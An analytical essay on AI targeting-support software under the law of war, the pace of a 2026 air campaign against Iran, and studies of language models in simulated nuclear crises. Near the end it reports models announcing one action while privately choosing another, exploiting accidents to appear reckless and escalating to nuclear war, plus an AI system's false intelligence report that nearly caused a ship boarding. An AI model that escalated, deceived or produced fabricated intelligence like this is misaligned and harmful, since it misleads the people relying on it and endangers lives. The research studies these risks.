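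Part of this follows from the larger number of targets alone. Crootof accepts that much, and writes that AI can magnify old sources of error and create new ones. Zhou and Greipl apply the same reasoning to policy, arguing that software cannot fix targeting rules that break the law and may spread their effects more quickly and widely.

It is harder to know whether slower work would catch the errors. Baker cites a 2005 study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, of the centre that directed air operations in the invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts, and they stopped to reconsider the risks of a strike while their American colleagues went ahead. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. This is evidence that slowing down helps, but the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so the comparison does not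 isolate the effect of time.

Baker's other example from Iraq is less convincing. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on senior Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none of them killed its intended target. Baker concludes that the process was too fast for anyone to discover that it was hitting the wrong buildings. But leaders move, and a slower process would have relied on even older reports of where they were. In Belgrade, the target was a building and someone did raise a doubt, but no reviewer went back to an independent source. Extra time is useful for fixed targets if somebody uses it to check the original evidence, but it may do harm when the target can leave.

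The claim about entrenchment also needs qualifying, because a shared platform can spread a correction as easily as an error. If one analyst adds a new clinic to the common map, every unit using the map can avoid the clinic. With paper files, the correction might never have left the analyst's office. Whether the software preserves mistakes or helps remove them depends on whether someone has the job, time and authority to keep the records accurate. The amplification argument thus implies that the same program could make a careful command safer and a careless one more dangerous.

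### Common ground and open disputes

The two sides agree on several points. Both hold people responsible for complying with the law, and both want commanders to keep the decision to use force. Crootof insists as firmly as any of the critics that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution". Dorsey, Zhou and Greipl accept that the software could help to protect civilians. The critics have also revised their view of the facts of Minab. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, accepts that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, but still argues that judgement is becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". The two sides still disagree on five questions.

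- What does the law demand of the person who approves an attack? The US manual on the law of war requires decisions in good faith on the information available. According to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, this does not mean perfection, though it probably does mean engaging seriously with that information. Amoroso and colleagues are stricter. From a reported error rate of about 10 per cent, they conclude that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. But every large campaign is virtually certain to include some mistakes, so the legal answer has to depend on how large the risk was and what more the attackers could have done to reduce it.

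- Is the speed necessary? Defenders say that a mobile enemy leaves no choice. Amoroso and colleagues reply that commanders often create the hurry themselves, and that fear of falling behind rivals encourages them to do so. A target that will still be there next week gives the defenders a much weaker argument than a launcher that is about to drive away.

- How do operators really behave? Many critics assume that people defer to machines. Shereshevsky objects that this may become "conventional wisdom" without evidence. He and two colleagues found no automation bias in experiments that, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets trusted an algorithm's advice more appropriately than comparable members of the public did. These results count against a blanket assumption of deference.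 They say less about what people do after months of pressure from superiors to approve more targets.

- How much does a human check add? Amoroso and colleagues think that under pressure it can become a "procedural façade of control". Those who blame institutions have more faith in review, provided that the reviewers are numerous enough and the rules oblige them to do it. The two sides could test this by counting how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch, and how many correct ones they reject.

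- Do safeguards work? Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and a co-author of the cadet study, told Defense One (2026) that training against automation bias "could be effective". Amoroso and colleagues also want training, along with interfaces that slow people down before the gravest decisions and a clear assignment of responsibility. The critics behind Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) object that armed forces deploy these tools without transparent testing, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether any safeguard has worked. Crootof thinks that good design could reduce most of the risks, but only in an institution that wants to reduce them. She would give it a reason to do so by creating a way for civilians to claim compensation for accidents in war.

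## What the law of war requires a person to do before an attack

The fullest list of an attacker's duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States and Iran signed without ratifying it and Israel never signed, so the treaty itself does not bind them. They must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires them to. A 2005 ICRC study concluded that the duties to verify a target, limit civilian harm, refrain from excessive attacks and call off mistaken ones have all become customary law. The US government has criticised the study's methods but accepts the substance of these duties. It has disagreed more about what an attacker must do when in doubt.

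Suppose a targeting database lists a building as a barracks. The entry is eight years old, and the file has no recent image. A campaign has begun, software has paired the building with an available aircraft, and an officer must decide whether to approve the strike.

### Checking what the target is

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Article 52(2) defines this as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States reads this definition more broadly than many states do, and includes economic assets that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports. A barracks qualifies under either reading. But the entry is only evidence that the building was a barracks eight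 years ago, so the officer still has to establish its current use.

The duty is to make an effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still be wrong. Quéguiner (2006), writing as a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that attackers need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment. But they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, and update their information if time passes between planning and attack. If in doubt, they must find out more before they strike. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction.

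Quéguiner applies this to the US strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003. US forces reportedly had fairly good evidence, partly from tracing satellite phones, that some senior figure was in a given building, but a leader may have changed phones before the attack. Quéguiner thinks an attack aimed at one individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. A fixed building is easier to check. The United States collects more imagery than its analysts can review, so it could hardly claim that it was unable to get a recent picture of the barracks.

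Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify applies at every stage of choosing a target, not only just before the strike, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians. Someone first decides which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for sorting potential targets into those classes, and selects the features to sort by. The potential targets are then sorted, and finally someone identifies and locates the particular target.

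A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal also read the duty broadly. It wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. On this reading, the duty in the barracks case began with the people who were supposed to keep the database current, long before the officer opened the file.

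Software can separate classifying a person as a target from locating him, two steps that older targeting often combined. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform does both at once. According to +972, the Israeli system Lavender marked a name, and a second program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when that person reached home. Both steps can go wrong. As a hypothetical example, if each were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be right in only 81 per cent of cases. A force therefore has to verify the person's location as well as his classification.

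### When doubt remains

Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) requires them, also in case of doubt, to presume that an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or school, is not contributing to military action.

The duty to verify applies whether or not the second rule protects the building. A planner could argue that it does not, because a barracks is not normally a civilian object, but the officer still needs to find out whether the building is a barracks. If a new image showed play equipment in the yard, the presumption would probably apply. Without a new image, the officer cannot know whether it does.

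The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject a general presumption of civilian status. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, quotes one of the manual's reasons, which was that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. Since 2023 the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The officer might argue that the eight-year-old entry is such information, but the manual also requires decisions to be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, as *A Commentary on the Amendments*, also in Articles of War, points out. An officer who could easily have ordered an image therefore cannot rely on good faith alone, even under the American text.

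US military lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. One of them, Michael Meier, wrote that the presumption already reflected US practice, but *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, questions his evidence.

Neither the treaty nor the manual says how much doubt is too much. A targeting program that scores people needs a threshold, however, and Wolf shows how the choice affects who is flagged. Suppose a system flags only people who match its whole profile of a fighter. Perhaps 1 in 100 of the people it flags is a civilian, but it misses half of the real fighters because they do not fit the profile. If the force accepts a 90 per cent match instead, it will find more of the fighters and wrongly flag more civilians. Choosing the threshold is partly a legal decision about doubt, so a force should not leave it to technicians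 alone.

### Limiting the harm and calling off the attack

If a new image confirms that soldiers still use the barracks, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires the planners to choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Quéguiner gives examples. In 1991 commanders advised pilots to attack bridges in Iraqi cities lengthwise, so that bombs that fell short or long would land in the river and not on houses. In 2003 US forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. Planners must also give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that poses the least danger to civilians.

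Where an attack takes place also matters. Wolf observes that attacking people in their homes, as Israel reportedly did with the help of "Where's Daddy?", appears to maximise harm to others. This raises a question under Article 57(2)(a)(ii) even if the software has identified the right man.

The planners must then judge proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison applies only to military objectives. If the barracks has become a clinic that no soldier uses, an attack is unlawful even at night when the clinic is empty. If soldiers are still there, the planners need current information about both the likely civilian harm and the military advantage. The old file will not show a block of flats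 built next door since it was compiled, and it may describe a garrison of 500 where 20 remain.

Lawyers assess the result by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight and allows that two competent commanders may differ on whether four expected deaths are excessive. Sincerity alone is not enough. If competent officers would have asked how old the entry was, an officer who never asked has not acted reasonably, however firmly he believed the label.

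The attacker's duties continue after an attack is approved. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off all attacks when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the decision but adds that the planners may still be liable for not doubting the target before the first wave.

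The rule applies to crews as well as planners. In another case from that campaign, a pilot noticed after releasing a guided weapon that the target was near a church, and steered the weapon into woods. A pilot who sees children in the yard of the supposed barracks cannot assume that headquarters knew about them, and must at least suspend the attack and report what he has seen. A force that uses software to get approvals to its crews faster therefore needs an equally fast way for crews to report doubts.

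### "Feasible" and the plea of lack of time

Most of these duties depend on the word "feasible", which states and commentators usually take to mean practicable or practically possible in light of humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which may be delay, extra staff, danger to troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. The duty to verify therefore differs from most rules of war, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, because a state may argue that one more check would be too great a military burden.

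The value of a check depends on how often the existing process is wrong. Suppose a new procedure halves the number of civilians a system wrongly flags as fighters. If 20 of every 100 people flagged are civilians, the procedure prevents 10 of these errors. If only 1 in 100 is a civilian, it prevents one error for every 200 people flagged. The delay the procedure causes might be feasible for the first system but not for the second.

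Commanders who set a pace too fast for their staff to check every target may want to plead lack of time. The argument for allowing this is that speed has military value and the law does not tell states how fast to fight. When the US Department of Defense revised its manual in 2023, it affirmed that the law does not prevent personnel from acting on good-faith assessments of the available information "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflicts. Quéguiner also accepts that targets which appear suddenly may require a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance. An officer with six minutes for a file usually had no say in how many files arrived, and it would be unfair to judge him as though he had had a day.

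The argument against accepting that verification was infeasible is that the plea is circular, because a force could reduce its own legal duties by ordering more strikes than it has time to verify. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which Quéguiner reads as including manoeuvres and deployments before combat. That is a good reason to apply it to the pace of a campaign too. The duty to verify also falls on those who plan attacks, and planners decide how many targets a staff must handle. If 12 analysts each work eight hours, they have 96 hours between them. A commander who orders them to handle 960 targets instead of 48 cuts the time for each from two hours to six minutes.

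Wolf's test counts slower operations as a military disadvantage, so it does not settle the dispute, but it does require the force to say what the speed is worth. Waiting a day for an image of a fixed building such as the barracks would usually make little military difference. Speed might matter more on the first day of a war, when hitting every barracks before the soldiers leave is a real advantage, but a force that starts a war chooses the day and can order the images in the weeks before. The need for speed is therefore a much weaker justification for planners than for the officer on shift, and it is weakest for fixed targets in an attack that the force itself has scheduled.

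Governments also decide how many people are available to check. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers, in addition to the cuts to civilian-harm staff. If a government dismisses such people, having too few of them is a weak excuse for failing to check.

### What software may do

The law of war does not forbid people to rely on machines when they carry out these duties. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement on this and equally broad agreement that there is some limit, but states have not agreed on where it lies. The ICRC holds that only people can make the legal determinations, such as whether a person is a lawful target or whether the expected harm is excessive. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) that the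 treaty supports this position because its reference to "those who plan or decide" implies a human being. One could answer that these words only identify who bears the duty, and that a commander might fulfil it by using a reliable instrument, as ships' captains do with radar.

A workable division is for software to find and compare facts and for a person to evaluate them. In the barracks case, software could flag the age of the entry, search for newer images, compare the address with a no-strike list and estimate the blast. The officer would decide whether too much doubt remained and whether the harm would be excessive. The two tasks cannot be fully separated, though, because the facts that software presents affect the evaluation. Greipl gives the example of a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian as a threat because their gait was missing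 from its training data, and a reviewer who shared the assumptions built into the system would probably not notice the error.

Wolf treats the choice of method as a precaution in itself, so a force may have to use software in some cases and avoid it in others. If analysts working by hand wrongly select fewer civilians than analysts with software, the force may have to accept the slower method. But Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the software must do worse. It follows that if tests show a system catching mistakes that people miss, with little military disadvantage, a commander who has the system and leaves it switched off has not done everything feasible. Quéguiner similarly argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons but must use the ones they have when this is practically possible, although many other writers leave the choice of weapon to the commander. A tool that flagged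 every target entry more than a year old would cost very little, and a force that had one would struggle to justify ignoring it.

To make such comparisons, a force has to know how often each method is wrong. Wolf therefore says the first possible precaution is to measure how often a system wrongly labels civilians or civilian objects as targets (its false positive rate). If that rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, and a force that has never measured the rate cannot rule this out.

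Relying on the output alone will usually fall short of what the law requires, and Wolf describes two ways a person can check it. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at some of the same data and asks whether the result seems right. This requires time, training and a system the reviewer can understand. The second is to check something the software did not use. Operators reportedly did this with Lavender's output by confirming that the person was male, but that check could not identify male civilians. In the barracks case, rereading the entry would be a weak plausibility test, while a new image would be independent evidence.

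### Whether the software needs its own legal review

Article 36 requires states that develop or acquire "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun explain that the position is less clear for decision-support software. The ICRC has argued that software built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare and that software which influences how forces use weapons is a method, so both need review.

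This would cover a tool that proposes targets, but taken literally it might also cover a weather forecast. A sensible limit would be to review functions that identify targets, rank them or estimate harm, and leave out those that only order spare parts. A platform such as Maven has both kinds of function, and it also changes after its first approval. US staff supporting Ukraine had suppliers retrain models overnight for snow, and a review completed before the retraining would not have tested the new version.

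Article 36 does not bind the United States, and lawyers dispute whether the duty has become customary law. Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons, but that term is narrower than the treaty's "means or method", so the policy may not cover a program that only gives advice. Even a thorough review could not approve each later strike. It could find a system lawful if staff check targets against recent images, but the officer in the barracks case would still have to obtain a recent image.

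### Who answers for a wrong attack

Suppose the officer approves the strike and the building turns out to be a clinic with 30 people inside. A prosecutor would first have to establish what the officer knew. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly mistook the clinic for a barracks would usually have a defence of mistake of fact.

If the officer suspected that the entry was out of date and approved the strike anyway, whether he is guilty of this crime depends on the court. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have interpreted as excluding ordinary recklessness. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined that court. An error rate would be useful evidence before a court that accepts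 recklessness, because an officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and checks none of them is aware of a serious risk, even if he does not know which ones are wrong.

Quéguiner writes that a chain of decisions has "as many levels of liability" as it has links. Intelligence staff answer for unreliable information, and commanders who had good information answer for misusing it through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Software lengthens the chain by adding the people who designed it, trained it and set its thresholds. Blanchard and Bruun call for more work on how this affects accountability.

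After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no such software, the committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to blame the aircrew, because others had given them the wrong target. It also advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

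A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. It answers for the acts of its armed forces and cannot transfer that responsibility to the company that supplied the software. If it has broken the rules, it may owe compensation under Article 91 and customary law. But the duty to verify is a duty of effort, so a state that took every feasible precaution and still hit the clinic may not have broken it. Crootof wants compensation for accidents to cover such cases. The state in the barracks case would find it hard to argue that it took every feasible precaution, because it would have to show that it could not have obtained a recent image or other good evidence, or that waiting for it would have caused a serious military disadvantage.

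## When speed is forced by the enemy and when it is chosen

The harm a delay does depends on what the target and the enemy do in the meantime. This is why it matters whether time pressure comes from the situation or from superiors, a distinction Amoroso and colleagues draw. When a missile is two minutes from a ship, the enemy has forced a deadline on the crew. An officer who must approve a strike on a barracks by noon, because the plan sends an aircraft there at one o'clock, has a deadline his own side chose.

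### What a delay costs

The table compares five decisions. Its entries are typical costs, not measurements, and a particular case may differ.

| Decision | Minutes of delay | Hours of delay | A day of delay | What a check can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile heading for a city | Lives | Too late | Too late | A second sensor reading, which may save a civilian or friendly aircraft |
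| Fire back at artillery that is shelling troops | More casualties | The guns have probably moved | The location is worthless | A warning that the guns stand beside homes |
| Strike a mobile launcher | It may fire or leave | It has probably gone | The location is worthless | Evidence that it is a launcher and not a fuel truck |
| Bomb a barracks on a planned list | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Little, unless the soldiers are about to leave | A recent image of who uses the building |
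| Board a ship suspected of carrying weapons parts | Usually nothing | Little on the open sea | The ship may reach port | A look at the evidence behind the suspicion |

Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes 20 that the enemy no longer uses, and a day spent checking new images reveals 15 of them. The check prevents 15 wrongful attacks, and nearly all the other targets are still there. If the list contained 1,000 launchers and 20 harmless trucks, a day of checking might also prevent 15 mistakes, but most of the launchers would have driven away.

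Saving time is most valuable to people under attack. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, credited AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. It makes sense to check warnings less than targets before sending them, because a crew that acts on a false warning usually loses some time and fuel, while one that acts on a false target may kill civilians.

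When the enemy forces the pace, people can still make some judgements in advance. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) points out that automated air defences already complete attacks without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. For example, a navy might decide in peacetime that its ships may fire automatically at objects heading straight for them above a certain speed. Such rules cannot cover every case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the USS Vincennes' destruction of the Iranian airliner as a human error by overwhelmed personnel within range of enemy aircraft. They were in real danger, which explains their haste but did not make their conclusion more accurate.

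### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and Israel struck more than 750 others, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The US pace then slowed, probably because commanders were saving scarce long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It rose again between the seventh and tenth days, when aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, and then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House gave a total of more than 13,000 targets for the first 38 days, which is about 325 a day after the first day.

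These totals are approximate. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Central Command had counted 900 targets after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three. At the end of March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of more than 11,000 targets in 30 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. Central Command's figure for the first month was more than 12,300, according to Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026).

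CSIS gives several reasons why the pace levelled off. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. New targets also probably came more slowly as the original list ran out, because staff had to identify and validate each one and prepare an attack on it. A shortage of validated targets may therefore have limited the campaign, however many detections Maven could process.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the pace of strikes in the opening days of the Iran campaign with that of earlier campaigns. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, calculated targets per day from the totals that armed forces had announced.

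| Campaign | Targets | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 2026, US and Israel | About 4,000, partly estimated | First four days | 1,000 |
| Gaza 2023, Israel | 11,000 | First 23 days | 478 |
| Lebanon 2024, Israel | 1,600 | First day | 1,600, falling to 280 later that week |
| Iran 2025, Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen 2025, US | More than 1,000 | 52 days | Just under 20 |
| Islamic State from 2014, US-led coalition | Just over 3,000 | First six months | About 17 |

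The US part of the 2026 figure comes from an announcement of more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel had announced 500 targets for the first day, and Airwars assumed that Israel kept up that rate because it dropped roughly the same number of bombs each day. Airwars calls the combined figure conservative. It also warns that targets, strikes and bombs are separate measures, that armed forces differ in which they disclose, and that none of them directly predicts how many civilians die.

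The comparison sets four days in Iran against a 23-day average in Gaza, and that average may hide a faster start. It also combines the strikes of two air forces. The United States alone struck about 500 targets a day at first, close to Israel's average in Gaza, so much of the record pace comes from two countries bombing at once. The difference from earlier US campaigns is still very large.

### How much of the pace was chosen

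The published totals do not separate planned targets from dynamic ones, but there is some evidence about the split. On 2 March Caine said that the opening salvos had hit "hundreds of preplanned targets" after months, and in some cases years, of planning, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). CSIS also says the first day's strikes came from Central Command's long-standing target list. The White House total, as Klare reports it, includes 1,450 industrial targets, or about 11 per cent. Factories cannot move, so at least that share was probably fixed.

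Dynamic strikes became more common later. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) reports that US forces carried out 200 of them in a single night at the end of March. Hegseth was referring to aircraft that received a new target, such as a launcher or a troop formation, while in flight. If US forces struck 300 to 500 targets in that 24-hour period too, roughly half of them were dynamic. But Hegseth may have chosen an unusually busy night to announce, and the 200 strikes may not have hit 200 different targets.

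On the first day, planners were therefore mostly carrying out old plans quickly, though they also faced some forced deadlines. Caine described the opening attack as a daylight strike based on a "trigger event", and the first day's bombing killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A chance to kill a leader may last only an hour, and soldiers elsewhere leave their barracks once the first bombs fall, so planners had a good reason to hit many targets at the same time.

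Staff did not have to check all the targets at once. US forces had been moving into position for 30 days before the attack, so staff could have spread a final check of 1,000 fixed targets over that time, at about 33 a day. They would have had to recheck any site that was likely to have changed, and taking new images might have strained some aircraft or satellites. Still, most of this work could have been finished before the surprise attack without slowing it down.

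### What the pace achieved

The main evidence for a fast opening is the fall in Iranian fire. Heinrichs (2026) calculates in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that Iran's missile and drone launches dropped by about 90 per cent within 100 hours and stayed low. The Spectator Australia gives similar figures for missiles, with launches falling from roughly 350 a day at the start to around 50.

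Destroying a launcher early prevents it from firing again, which can save lives and interceptor missiles. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90 per cent of incoming drones and missiles. At those rates, 35 to 70 missiles would get through on a day when 350 were fired, compared with 5 to 10 on a day when 50 were fired.

But CSIS offers other possible reasons for the drop. The killing of Iranian leaders may have disrupted the chain of command, and Iran may have been rationing its remaining missiles and keeping its launchers hidden. Launches also rebounded slightly, with attacks on Saudi Arabia increasing after the seventh day and Kuwait reporting a resurgence on the fifteenth.

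US forces hit nearly 2,000 targets in those first 100 hours, according to Admiral Cooper's figures in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*. They struck about 11,000 more over the next five weeks, while Iranian fire remained low but did not stop. Heinrichs's data are therefore better evidence for a fast, prepared opening than for the pace that followed it. Supporters can reply that the later strikes kept Iran from recovering, but testing that would require knowing what Iran would have done if the bombing had slowed.

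Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region, according to The Washington Institute. Turse (2026) concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that none of President Trump's stated goals had been met. The verdicts depend partly on which goals one counts. Hegseth had promised at the start to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure it never had nuclear weapons. An enemy that loses most of its launchers can still have enough to keep fighting.

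By late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. O'Connor also cites a report that Cooper told Washington in July that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his account, the targeting systems are designed to generate as many valuable targets as possible, not to assess whether more strikes will bring success, and focusing too much on the number of targets can distract leaders from that question.

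Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, goes further than Feldstein, blaming the US Air Force's obsession with tempo and arguing that air power failed in Iran even with help from AI. The unresolved war does not prove that a slower campaign would have done better. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, so the problem of destroying targets without winning is much older than Maven. Feldstein's narrower point is better supported, because the force had nearly run out of listed targets without ending the war.

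Choosing a slower pace can also leave time for political judgement. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser asks whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser asks whether the force should carry it out. A lawful strike may split a coalition or anger a country whose help a peace settlement needs. Software that finds targets faster does not speed up this political assessment, and a commander who has promised a certain number of strikes by evening may be tempted to skip it.

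### When each side speeds up because the other does

Defenders of speed argue that even if commanders create their own deadlines today, they may have to act fast once their rivals choose to do so. Suppose two armies each spend ten minutes checking a target before firing at the other's launchers. If one army cuts its check to five minutes, it can fire first and lose fewer launchers. The other then does the same to catch up. Neither army now has an advantage in speed, and both make more mistakes, but neither wants to be the only one to return to ten minutes.

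This argument is most persuasive when the two sides can destroy each other's forces within minutes, as the United States and China might. It gives less reason to rush an attack on an Iranian factory. NTD reported that by the end of March the United States controlled the air well enough to send B-52 bombers over Iran. Iran could therefore do little to punish the United States for taking another day over a fixed target.

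Faster decisions on both sides also make accidental escalation more likely. Staff have less time to discover a false alarm before someone acts on it, and the opponent sees the action but not the mistake behind it. If the opponent also responds quickly, the first side may think the response confirms its original fear. Amoroso and colleagues discuss a legal form of this problem, "putative" self-defence, in which a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack and strikes back. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify the strike.

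In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at a special operations command had relied on false information from an AI system, according to *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. The military sent up aircraft and prepared to board the ship. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

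The claim that the incident "almost started a war" comes from an unnamed source, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. According to the published accounts, the cause was a false output, not a shortage of time. When a claim concerns a cargo ship on the open sea, a staff usually has hours or days to trace it to its source, and in this case somebody eventually found the error. If the two countries had already been fighting, with each expecting the other to strike first, officials might have acted before they found it.

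### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also looked for escalation in the advice and choices of language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the actions, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and full strategic nuclear war at 1,000, but did not show the models the scores.

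Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median stayed at about 850 in both, so a deadline did not affect every model in the same way. Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, and the most they did was reduce the violence.

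Payne's games also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents by appearing reckless. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had pushed an already extreme choice further. After nuclear threats or attacks, opponents backed down only about a quarter of the time.

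The deadlines in these games limited the number of turns, after which a losing player's defeat became final. They changed what a player stood to lose but did not shorten its reasoning, so the results do not show that having less time to think makes models more aggressive. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. With 21 games and three models, a few unusual games could have a large effect. The models were also acting as leaders, whereas a real staff would ask a model for advice that people could reject.

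A larger test found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats to use them were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. When the researchers added statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

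The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for a staff in a hurry. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with time to ask only once would see a single answer with a short justification, and might not realise that asking again could change the advice.

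Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so their test cannot show whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent. They cite an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The results of their own test apply only to the model versions they used, in English. Their scenarios also had no option to consult allies or request more information, so the test cannot show whether a model would advise a leader to wait when waiting was possible.

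## Whether operators trust these systems too much or too little

Researchers can tell whether a group of users is more prone to automation bias or algorithm aversion only if they count both kinds of error and know how often the machine's advice was correct. Few studies of military users have done this. The most direct evidence comes from an aircraft-identification task that researchers gave first to members of the public and later to American cadets.

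### A little knowledge of AI

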